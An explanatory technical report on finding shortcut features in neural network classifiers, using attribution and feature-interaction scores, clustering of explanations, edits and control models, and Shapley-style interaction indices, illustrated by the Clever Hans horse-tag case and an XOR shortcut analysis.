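# Detecting shortcut features in neural network classifiers with feature-interaction attribution

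## Shortcuts, attributions and interactions

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "horse" or "car". A neural network classifier learns to do this from labelled examples. It computes a raw score for each class, called the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, describe such a score as the amount of evidence for or against a class. The input features are the numbers the network receives, such as the brightness of each pixel. "Feature" can also mean something larger that those numbers make up, such as a logo or a patch of grass.

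Some classifiers score well by relying on shortcut features, which have little to do with the task. Feature-interaction attribution techniques measure how much of a classifier's output depends on several input features acting together. Researchers use them to look for shortcuts, among other things.

### Shortcut features and core features

A shortcut feature is an input cue that predicts the label in the training data for an unintended reason, so it fails when conditions change. A core feature is a cue that the classifier is meant to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because pneumonia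 rates differ between hospitals.

Which cues count as core depends on what people want from the classifier. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, uses the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. A lake in the background is a shortcut if the task is to judge the bird, but it would be the core feature if the task were to judge the habitat. The images and labels alone don't determine which task is intended.

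Researchers have not agreed on a single formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy until the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. A feature can meet one of these definitions but not another. For example, a large printed caption may have no causal link to the label and still be hard to disrupt. The definition in this report combines failure under changed conditions with the intention behind the task.

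In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses local image patterns into statistics and applies a linear rule to them. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The network led by 12 points averaged over all classes, but the two were almost level on horses. There the Fisher vector classifier reached an average precision of 80.45 and the network 81.60, where 100 means that every picture with a horse ranks above every picture without one.

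The researchers then traced each model's score back to the pixels and drew the results as heatmaps. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a photographer's source tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it "horse". Removing the tag from the horse picture left the network's answer virtually unchanged. These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they changed only the tag, and the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed with it.

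The tag appeared on only a fifth of the horse pictures, so it cannot by itself account for a score of 80. Many of the other horse pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the classifier relied on hurdles and similar surroundings. The neural network also used a shortcut for aeroplanes, its second-best class. It relied on the strips of padding that the software had added to make pictures square, which were mostly plain blue sky in the aeroplane pictures.

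"Clever Hans" in the paper's title refers to a horse that performed in Germany in the early twentieth century and seemed to read and do arithmetic, tapping out its answers with a hoof. The psychologist Pfungst tested the horse and reported the results in his book *Clever Hans*. When shown a number on a card, the horse tapped it correctly in 98% of trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% if nobody present did. With large blinders on, it was right in 89% of trials if it could see the questioner and in 6% if it could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that the questioner unintentionally made when the taps reached the right number.

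### Why test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

However many questions Hans answered correctly in front of people who knew the answers, his performances would not have shown whether he could do arithmetic. The usual test of a classifier has the same weakness. Developers shuffle a dataset, train on one part and test on the rest, so the test pictures contain the same cues as the training pictures, at about the same rates.

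Suppose every horse picture in a collection had a tag and no other picture did. The rules "answer horse if there is a tag" and "answer horse if there is a horse" would then give the same answer for every picture from that source, so any score computed from their answers would be the same, however large the test set. If the tag and the horse coincide most of the time but not always, the scores may differ a little, but a high score alone is still not enough to tell which rule produced it.

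In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer went with the class, so it had learned position.

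To separate two rules, a tester needs inputs on which they disagree. Li and colleagues use such inputs to measure shortcut bias. Their example is a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, where the task is to say whether the digit is below 5. They take pairs of images that differ in colour but belong to the same digit class, and pairs that differ in digit class but share a colour. For each kind of pair, they compute how often the model gives both images the same answer, minus how often the true labels agree. The shortcut bias is half the gap between the two values. A model that uses only colour gets −1 on the pairs that differ in colour and +1 on the pairs that differ in digit class, so its bias is 1. A model that uses only the digit gets 0 on both, so its bias is 0. The measure can't be computed if every low digit in the set is red and every high digit is green, because neither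 kind of pair exists.

Testers can make or collect such inputs if they already suspect the cue, but a cue can go unnoticed, as the horse tags did for almost a decade. A drop in accuracy on new data, as with the pneumonia detector, suggests that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cue.

### Attribution and baseline

Attribution is a way to search for the cue without first guessing what it is. An attribution is a score for how much one input feature contributed to one model output. An attribution method takes a trained classifier and a single input and returns one score per feature. For images, people usually display these scores as a heatmap.

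A feature's contribution to a prediction only has meaning relative to a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. The baseline is the reference input that represents this absence. It is often a black image for image inputs, and zeros in place of the word vectors for text. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common baselines, including the average of the data, a sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image. The choice of baseline somewhat changes what the attribution measures about a prediction.

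The method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, Integrated Gradients, is the starting point for several of the interaction methods. Write $F$ for the model's output (here the logit of one class), $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The factor in front is the difference between feature $i$'s actual value and its baseline value, so a feature at its baseline scores zero. The fraction inside the integral is a partial derivative, or slope, which measures how fast the output rises when feature $i$ alone increases a little. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all features move together in a straight line from the baseline to the input, like a picture fading in from black. The integral is the average slope along that line. Multiplying it by the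 difference gives the part of the output's change attributed to feature $i$. The slope at the input alone could miss this change, because the output may have levelled off before the end of the line. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, which the paper says takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

The scores have a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

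If the horse logit is 7 for a photograph and 1 for a black baseline image, the pixel scores add up to 6. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that this makes it possible to interpret each score as a contribution to part of the change in the logit. Some texts, including the review by Samek and colleagues, state that the scores add up to $F(x)$ alone, which is true only if the baseline output is zero. Completeness determines only the sum of the scores, so it leaves open how to divide an effect that no single feature produces on its own.

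### Interaction

Take two features that can each be on or off. "On" means that the feature has its value from the input, and "off" that it has its baseline value. Write $f(1,0)$ for the output with feature 1 on and feature 2 off, and so on. With feature 2 on, switching on feature 1 changes the output by $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$. With feature 2 off, it changes the output by $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$. The pairwise interaction is the difference between these two effects:

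$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

Exchanging the two features does not change the value. The value is zero exactly when the function is additive, meaning that all four outputs can be written as a constant plus one contribution from each feature. In general, an interaction is the part of a model's output that depends on features jointly and cannot be written as a sum of separate contributions. With more than two features, the value for a pair can also depend on whether the others are on or off.

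For features that vary continuously, the counterpart is the mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$. It gives the rate at which the slope in $x_1$ changes as $x_2$ increases. A table of these second derivatives for every pair of features is the Hessian. Adding up the mixed derivative over the whole square between "both off" and "both on" gives exactly the four-term difference:

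$$\int_0^1\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2 = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

The mixed derivative at a single point can differ greatly from the four-term difference. For $f = x_1^2x_2^2$, the mixed derivative is $4x_1x_2$, which is 0 at the baseline and 4 at the input, while the four-term difference is 1. This is one reason Integrated Hessians, a later method, sums second derivatives along a path.

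Interaction is different from nonlinearity and correlation. The function $x_1^2 + x_2$ is nonlinear in $x_1$, but it is additive, so its interaction is zero. Features that are correlated in the data also need not interact in the model. Tags and horses may always appear together while the classifier simply adds up the evidence from each. Interaction also depends on the scale of the output. If two features each add 1 to a logit that starts at 0, their interaction in the logit is zero, but in a two-class model the corresponding probabilities are about 0.50, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, and the same four-term difference gives −0.08.

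The table shows two invented horse classifiers that use the same two features, a tag ($x_1$) and the outline of a horse ($x_2$). The additive classifier computes $x_1 + x_2$ and the joint classifier computes $2x_1x_2$. The baseline has both features off.

| | Additive classifier | Joint classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Output, tag off, outline off | 0 | 0 |
| Output, tag on, outline off | 1 | 0 |
| Output, tag off, outline on | 1 | 0 |
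| Output, tag on, outline on | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients score of the tag | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients score of the outline | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | 2 |

For a picture with both features, Integrated Gradients returns the same attributions, (1, 1), for both classifiers. In the joint classifier, the slope in $x_1$ is $2x_2$, which grows from 0 to 2 along the integration path and averages 1. But in a picture of a tagged car, the tag alone raises the additive classifier's horse logit by 1 and has no effect on the joint classifier's.

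Any function of two on/off features has the form $f(0,0) + m_1x_1 + m_2x_2 + I x_1x_2$, where the main effects $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the effects of turning on each feature alone, and $I$ is the interaction. Integrated Gradients, applied to this formula, gives feature 1 the score $m_1 + I/2$. Feature 1 therefore gets the same score of 1 whether its main effect is 1 with no interaction, 0 with an interaction of 2, or 2 with an interaction of −2. The last case describes a classifier that needs either the tag or the outline and gains nothing from having both.

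Other single-feature methods have the same problem. For example, if each feature is scored by how far the output falls when that feature alone is switched off, the joint classifier and the additive function $2x_1 + 2x_2$ both get (2, 2). Two features produce three outputs besides the baseline's, and two scores cannot in general encode three independent numbers. With ten features, there are 1,023 such outputs and only ten scores.

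Even the equal split is a convention. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero for both features. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the features can be switched on, assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". The four-term difference for this input is 1 under either method.

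## How interaction scores are read as evidence of a shortcut

A classifier can use a shortcut feature in several ways, and each produces a different pattern of main effects and interactions. Let $s$ be a shortcut, such as the photographer's tag, and $c$ a core feature, such as the outline of a horse. Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The table shows the scores of four invented horse classifiers for a picture with both features, measured against a baseline with neither.

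| | Tag only | Weighted sum | Either one suffices | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | $s$ | $0.5s + 0.5c$ | $\min(1, s + c)$ | $sc$ |
| Output, tag alone | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output, outline alone | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output, both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Main effect of the tag | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Main effect of the outline | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Integrated Gradients (tag, outline) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

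All four classifiers give a tagged horse the same output. Integrated Gradients distinguishes the tag-only classifier from the other three but gives those three identical scores. The main effects and the interaction, taken together, differ for all four.

The tag-only classifier misses every untagged horse and labels every tagged car as a horse. In the weighted sum, the tag adds 0.5 to any picture's total, and whether that changes the label depends on the rest of the evidence.

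A negative interaction suggests that two features are redundant, so that once one is present, the other adds nothing. If either a tag or a horse's outline is enough for a classifier to predict "horse", it does well on untagged horses, which makes the shortcut easy to overlook, but it still classifies a tagged car as a horse. A positive interaction suggests that the classifier depends on the features together. If it requires both the tag and the outline, it does not classify a tagged car as a horse, but it fails to recognise an untagged horse.

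Real classifiers mix these patterns. Computing the interaction on the logit is safer, because two features whose effects on the logit only add can appear redundant in the probability.

### Shortcuts that leave no interaction

The interaction is zero for the tag-only classifier and for the weighted sum, although both use the tag. A shortcut that acts additively produces no interaction, so an auditor must find it by its main effect rather than by looking only at the pairs with the largest interactions.

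A linear network, which has no activation functions, can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so any shortcut it learns acts additively. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out how much such a network comes to rely on one. In their model, the training data form clusters. Most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut, and a few belong to clusters that conflict with it. The network learns directions that point towards large clusters faster, and it still gives them more weight when training has finished. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other and all clusters have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the size of the weight for cluster $k$ is

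$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its centre from the origin. Take a distance of 1 and a variance of 1. A cluster with 45% of the data then gets a weight of 0.31, and a cluster with 5% gets 0.05. If the variance is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance therefore matters most when examples within a cluster differ a lot from each other.

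Lim and colleagues saw the same dependence on variance in a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters of points. They also split the output of a small image network into components and drew a heatmap for each. On bird photographs, the components a network learns fastest focused on the background.

### When an expected interaction is missing

An interaction score of zero can be evidence of a shortcut. Some tasks require combining features because no single legitimate feature predicts the label. If a classifier scores well on such a task but shows no interaction between those features, it must be using something else.

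LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a task of this kind. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two numbers, $y = -x_1x_2$, which is +1 when they differ and −1 when they are equal. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label on its own. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut and equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the training examples, so a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger shortcut. The remaining numbers are random noise.

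With −1 as "off" and +1 as "on", an XOR classifier that outputs $-x_1x_2$ has an interaction of $-1-1-1-1 = -4$ between $x_1$ and $x_2$. A shortcut classifier that outputs $x_3$ has an interaction of 0 for that pair and a main effect of 2 for $x_3$. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the shortcut classifier is still right on 99% of test examples from the same source, but the missing interaction reveals the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar track the network's weights rather than computing attribution scores, but their results indicate which of these two functions training produces.

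The model is a two-layer ReLU network. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces negative values with zero and multiplies the result by an output weight. The weights start small and random. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a new batch of examples at each step and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error.

Very early in training, each neuron's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as its output weight. After that, the weight on $x_3$ grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR pattern also grow at a rate proportional to their size, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so they fall far behind. Soon the network's output has the same sign as $x_3$ on typical inputs.

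The last phase takes up most of training. The network already classifies the examples that agree with the shortcut by a wide margin, so they contribute little to further updates. The weight on $x_3$ keeps growing, but more slowly, and it exponentially suppresses the growth of the XOR weights.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it disagrees. This happens with about as many training examples as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut. The full proof covers only a near-total correlation, in which $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, but the part about the early phases also holds when $\lambda$ is constant.

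For a constant $\lambda$, the evidence for the rest of training comes from simulations and an idealised calculation. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten neurons, some neurons picked up the XOR pattern after about 500 steps if $\lambda$ was large enough. The calculation, for a single neuron, gives the XOR weight a growth rate of

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples contradict the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do.

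The simulated networks retained the shortcut, $x_3$, after learning XOR. Some neurons specialised in XOR and others in $x_3$. If the two groups are fully separate, the output is a function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ plus a function of $x_3$. Finding the expected interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, because $x_3$ can still affect the output as a main effect.

On the coloured digits, Li and colleagues likewise found that a network learned the colour quickly and the digit later. They argue that small batches favour core features, while using the whole dataset at every step favours shortcuts. This seems to conflict with the XOR result, but the assumptions differ. Li and colleagues assume that the network already has separate groups of weights for the core feature and the shortcut, and in their theory the randomness of small batches moves training towards the core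 feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar start from random weights and require batches large enough to keep that randomness small.

The network learns the shortcut before the XOR rule, even though only the XOR rule is always right. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024) explain such preferences by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

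In one study, researchers generated 100-dimensional inputs from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. They embedded each number along its own random direction and made the shortcut more available by scaling it up. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. With enough scaling, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with depth, and it was larger with ReLU or tanh activations than in linear networks. Lim and colleagues also derive a shortcut preference in linear networks, but theirs comes from the share of examples that carry the shortcut.

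Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule that a wide two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the feature's scale and $\mu$ is a number that rises with its predictivity. For example, $\mu$ is 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.90 and 1.04 for 0.85, so the network is more sensitive to the less predictive feature once its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation simplifies the network's behaviour and assumes that the data vary little within each class, so this threshold is a rough guide.

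Size has a similar effect in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle's colour even if the square's colour was more predictive. On bird photographs, shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds in front of the wrong background.

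A combination such as XOR has low availability because no weighted sum of the inputs can express it. Hermann and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks relied on a less predictive feature with a linear relation to the label rather than a more predictive one with a nonlinear relation. An expected interaction is therefore most likely to be missing when a simple cue competes with a complicated combination.

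A missing interaction suggests a shortcut only if the task is known to require combining the features and the score can detect the interaction. Some methods return zero for a ReLU network even when the features interact, because the network's second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. An auditor can check for this by running the same method on a model known to combine the features.

### From many scores to a suspected cue

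An audit starts with scores for many inputs, all computed for the same output and with the same kind of baseline. A single picture can mislead, since only about a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag. Likewise, in an example from *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023), a high score for the word "not" in one sentence doesn't show that the model ignores the context whenever "not" appears.

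The next step is to combine the scores without letting opposite signs cancel. If the baseline in the XOR example is changed to 0 for both features, the interaction becomes $-x_1x_2$, which is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. The average is 0, as if the features did not interact, while the average absolute value is 1. But with absolute values, random errors no longer cancel either and can make a useless pair look important, so it helps to keep the signed scores too and look at their distribution.

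Ebert and colleagues aggregate scores for single words. For each text, they build a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, which is the item's score with the largest absolute value in that text. They keep the five largest entries, set the rest to zero and scale the vector to a standard length so that texts are comparable.

Averages over a whole dataset can hide a cue that affects only a few inputs, so the third step is to cluster the explanations. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced a semi-automated method for this, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which links similar heatmaps within a class. The eigenvalues of a matrix describing these links indicate the number of clusters, and a person then inspects each cluster.

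Reading the eigenvalues by eye is impractical for a dataset with hundreds of classes. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore gave each class a score for how cleanly its heatmaps separate into clusters, so that people can inspect the most suspicious classes first. A high score only marks a class as a candidate for a shortcut, since horses photographed from the front might also form a cluster.

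Ebert and colleagues similarly clustered their word lists. The method isolated a planted two-word shortcut perfectly. They had trained BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews, and they then applied the method to 2,500 reviews it had classified as negative. In one of the five clusters, the highest-scoring terms were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". These came from ratings such as "3 out of 10", which reveal the label. Ratings appeared in 98% of that cluster's reviews, but the cluster captured only half of the 245 reviews with ratings. In most of the other reviews with ratings, at most one of the five highest-scoring terms was a digit.

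Interaction scores are well suited to ratings such as "3 out of 10". The number 3 occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so counting how often each word goes with each label did not reveal the pattern. The cluster shows only that "3" and "10" receive high scores in the same reviews, while their interaction score would show whether the model uses them jointly. Clustering also works on pair scores, though the lists become long, since a review of 100 words has 4,950 pairs. The method of Ebert and colleagues also ignores word order, so it can't find shortcuts that depend on word order.

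With clustering, a person still has to recognise what the inputs in a cluster have in common. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) notes that networks can classify sex and race from brain scans, although clinicians generally can't identify the features involved. Its method locates candidate regions by correlating summaries of many heatmaps, so the cue doesn't have to be visible to people.

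### Control models and edits

A high score may reflect the input or the attribution method rather than anything the classifier learned about the label. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attribution scores depend on how prominent a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task. It applies this objection to the horse example, in which a heatmap highlighted a tag that turned out to be specific to horse pictures. That result does not establish that heatmaps reveal shortcuts in general.

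A control model helps test whether a shortcut produced an interaction. The auditor trains the same network on data in which the suspected cue is not correlated with the label. If the cue is a tag in the picture, for example, the auditor can add it to pictures of every class equally often. If a pair of features has the same interaction in both models, the correlation between the cue and the label did not produce it. The auditor trains the control model after clustering, because they must know the suspected cue to break its link with the label.

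*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a more extensive comparison, with classifiers trained at eleven shortcut rates from 0% to 100%. As the rate rises, the classifier relies less on the real concepts in the image, so the average absolute scores of those concepts should fall. But for one version of PCBM, a concept-based method, the scores on face photographs jumped at a rate of 100%, when accuracy on clean images had collapsed. The correlation between the scores and a measure of the classifier's reliance on real concepts was −0.84, whereas a good method would give a strongly positive value. Larger scores therefore do not always mean greater reliance, even among comparable models.

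The last step is to edit the suspected cue and measure how the output changes. Anders and colleagues define a classifier's sensitivity to a cue as

$$S = \frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x \in X^-} \big|f(h(x)) - f(x)\big|,$$

where $X^-$ is a set of inputs without the cue and $h$ adds the cue to an input. A second version removes the cue from inputs that have it. Adding is often easier, because an opaque tag destroys the pixels beneath it and the editor has to invent replacements.

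It is best to test both removing the tag from a tagged horse picture and adding it to a car picture, as the table of four classifiers shows. If either feature is enough, only adding the tag changes the classifier's answer, whereas a classifier that needs both features responds only to the removal. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried both edits on the horse classifier, and each changed its answer. For those pictures, this rules out both of these types and fits a classifier that uses only the tag or a weighted sum with a large weight on the tag. The edits don't rely on the heatmap, so they also answer the objection in *Feature salience* for this case.

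Ebert and colleagues tested a toxic-comment classifier by inserting words into comments and masking them. They took the ten words with the highest average scores in toxic comments and inserted each at a random place in 10,000 non-toxic ones. This raised the predicted probability of "toxic" by 0.41 on average. Inserting words chosen for their association with the toxic label raised it by 0.31, and inserting identity terms, which earlier work had flagged as a possible source of bias, raised it by 0.06. Masking the same three sets of words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34, 0.22 and 0.12, respectively. In this test, the words chosen by score affected the model more than those chosen by association with the label.

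To measure the interaction between the tag and the horse, the auditor needs four versions of each picture: one with both, one with only the tag, one with only the horse, and one with neither. Editing one cue at a time isn't enough. With all four versions, the auditor can compute the four-term difference directly from the classifier's outputs. Edits can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a change in output may be partly a reaction to the edit itself. Ebert and colleagues accepted some ungrammatical text because many of the original comments were ungrammatical anyway.

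### Why a score cannot show that an interaction is spurious

In the table of four classifiers, swapping the tag and the outline changes nothing for the classifiers in which either feature is enough or both are needed. Their scores therefore cannot be used to tell which feature is the shortcut, or whether either is.

The same function can be right for one task and wrong for another. Suppose a film review classifier raises the score for "negative" only when both "not" and "good" are present. It computes $sc$ and has an interaction of +1, as does a horse classifier that needs both the photographer's tag and the horse's outline. Only the review task requires combining the two features, since a photographer's tag has no bearing on whether an image shows a horse.

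Edits show that a classifier depends on a cue, but not whether it should. Many people would accept that an insult makes a comment more likely to be toxic. But the toxicity classifier also labelled "dogs pee more than they poo" as toxic, which seems to be a mistake, and Ebert and colleagues traced the label to the word "pee". Anders and colleagues note that whether a cue is a Clever Hans artifact or a harmless feature often depends on expectations and expert knowledge. Li and colleagues call a feature a shortcut only relative to another feature, and their measure needs true labels from outside the model.

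Changing the data can test whether a cue fails under new conditions, which is part of what makes it a shortcut. For the horse tags, researchers could collect photographs from other sources, where the tag is no longer associated with horses, and check whether accuracy falls. This test is especially useful for cues like those in the brain scans, where experts cannot see the feature and so cannot judge whether a classifier should use it.

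## Shapley-style interaction indices and their axioms

In a real picture, the interaction between the tag and the outline can depend on which other features are present. For example, a horse classifier might combine the two only in pictures that also contain a hurdle. An interaction index reduces all these cases to one score for each group of features.

The three indices in this section come from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff. All three indices are defined using a set function $v$, where $v(S)$ is the output when the features in subset $S$ are on and the rest are off. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, or 32,768 for a 15-word sentence. For longer inputs, researchers estimate the indices from a sample of subsets, as in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley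 and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026).

### What "off" means

A classifier needs a complete input, so an auditor has to replace any feature that is off with something else. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) uses the simplest choice, a fixed baseline value.

The alternative is to try many replacements for the missing features and average the outputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares 80 explanation methods, covers several ways to draw the replacements. The auditor can draw each missing feature separately from the data, or copy all of them together from one random example. A conditional draw uses only examples that match the input on the features that are kept.

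These choices matter most when a shortcut is correlated with a core feature. Suppose the tag and the outline each appear in half of all pictures, and 90% of pictures have either both or neither. The table shows the interaction between the tag and the outline in a picture that has both, for each of the four horse classifiers from the previous section.

| Replacement for a feature that is off | Tag only | Weighted sum | Either one suffices | Both are needed |
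|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline value (absent) | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Missing features copied together | 0 | 0 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| Each missing feature drawn separately | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Conditional draw | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.35 |

Random draws shrink the interaction, and can reduce it almost to zero, because a missing tag is often replaced by another tag. If the auditor draws each feature separately from horse pictures alone, and 90% of those have the tag and 90% have the outline, the interaction for the classifier that requires both is 0.01 instead of 1.

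Conditional draws can also create an interaction. The tag-only classifier ignores the outline, but if the outline is on and the tag is off, 90% of the matching pictures have a tag, so the average output is 0.9. The four-term difference is then $1 - 1 - 0.9 + 0.5 = -0.4$, as if the classifier used two redundant features. For the classifier that needs both features, the interaction changes sign. All four classifiers get nearly the same score, although they behave very differently on a tagged car.

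An auditor looking for a shortcut usually wants to know whether the classifier would respond to the cue if the rest of the picture stayed the same. A baseline or an unconditional draw suits that question better than a conditional draw. However, methods other than conditional draws produce inputs that rarely or never occur, and the classifier's output on those may mean little. *Explaining by Removing* favours conditional draws, whose scores describe the information that features carry.

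*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows how conditioning can make an unrelated feature look relevant. In its example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is $G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + \text{noise}$, where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten and $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes. $C$ is unrelated to $Y$, so it doesn't predict diabetes on its own. But a big breakfast can explain a high reading. With the paper's numbers, a reading of 130 means a 97% chance of diabetes if $C$ is 30, and only 21% if $C$ is 60.

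The best classifier for this task has the additive logit $0.4G - 0.16C - 43.7$, so with fixed baselines the interaction is exactly zero. With conditional draws, an interaction appears because switching on $C$ changes the average logit only when $G$ is on. Martin and Haufe propose using a causal diagram and treating the other features as if someone had set them by hand. Carbohydrates then get a score of zero, which is correct as a statement about diabetes. But it is the wrong answer for an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier uses carbohydrates, since the logit falls as $C$ rises.

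### Dividends

Once the auditor has chosen what "off" means, the set function splits into dividends. The dividend of a set is the part of the output that belongs to exactly that set and to none of its smaller subsets:

$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. For a single feature, the dividend is the change in output when that feature alone is switched on. For a pair, it is the four-term difference with all other features off. For a triple it is

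$$v(123) - v(12) - v(13) - v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) - v(\varnothing).$$

The dividends of all subsets of $S$, including the empty one, sum to $v(S)$, so the dividends contain the same information as the set function. A pair's interaction can vary with the other features because, when a third feature is on, the four-term difference for the pair equals the pair's own dividend plus the dividend of the triple.

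A 15-word input has 32,767 dividends, not counting the empty set's, which is too many to read. Only 15 of these belong to single words and 105 to pairs. When an auditor wants scores only for single features and pairs, the three indices differ most in how they treat the dividends of larger sets.

A hypothetical horse classifier has three features: a tag, a hurdle and the outline of a horse. It outputs 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. No single feature or pair has any effect by itself, so the dividend of the triple is 1 and all the others are 0.

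### Three indices

All three indices generalise the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to score single players. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when feature $i$ is switched on, taken over all orders in which the features can be switched on one at a time. Equivalently, it splits each dividend equally among the features in its set. In the three-feature example, each feature gets 1/3.

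The Shapley interaction index does something similar for groups. As Dhamdhere and colleagues describe it, one glues the features of $S$ together into a single artificial player and puts the players in a random order. The score is the average interaction within $S$ when the features before it in the order are on. In dividends,

$$I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{a(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

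In the example, the tag and the outline interact only if the hurdle is already on. When the pair is treated as one unit, the hurdle comes before it in half of the orders, so the pair's index is 1/2. The index for a single feature is its Shapley value, 1/3.

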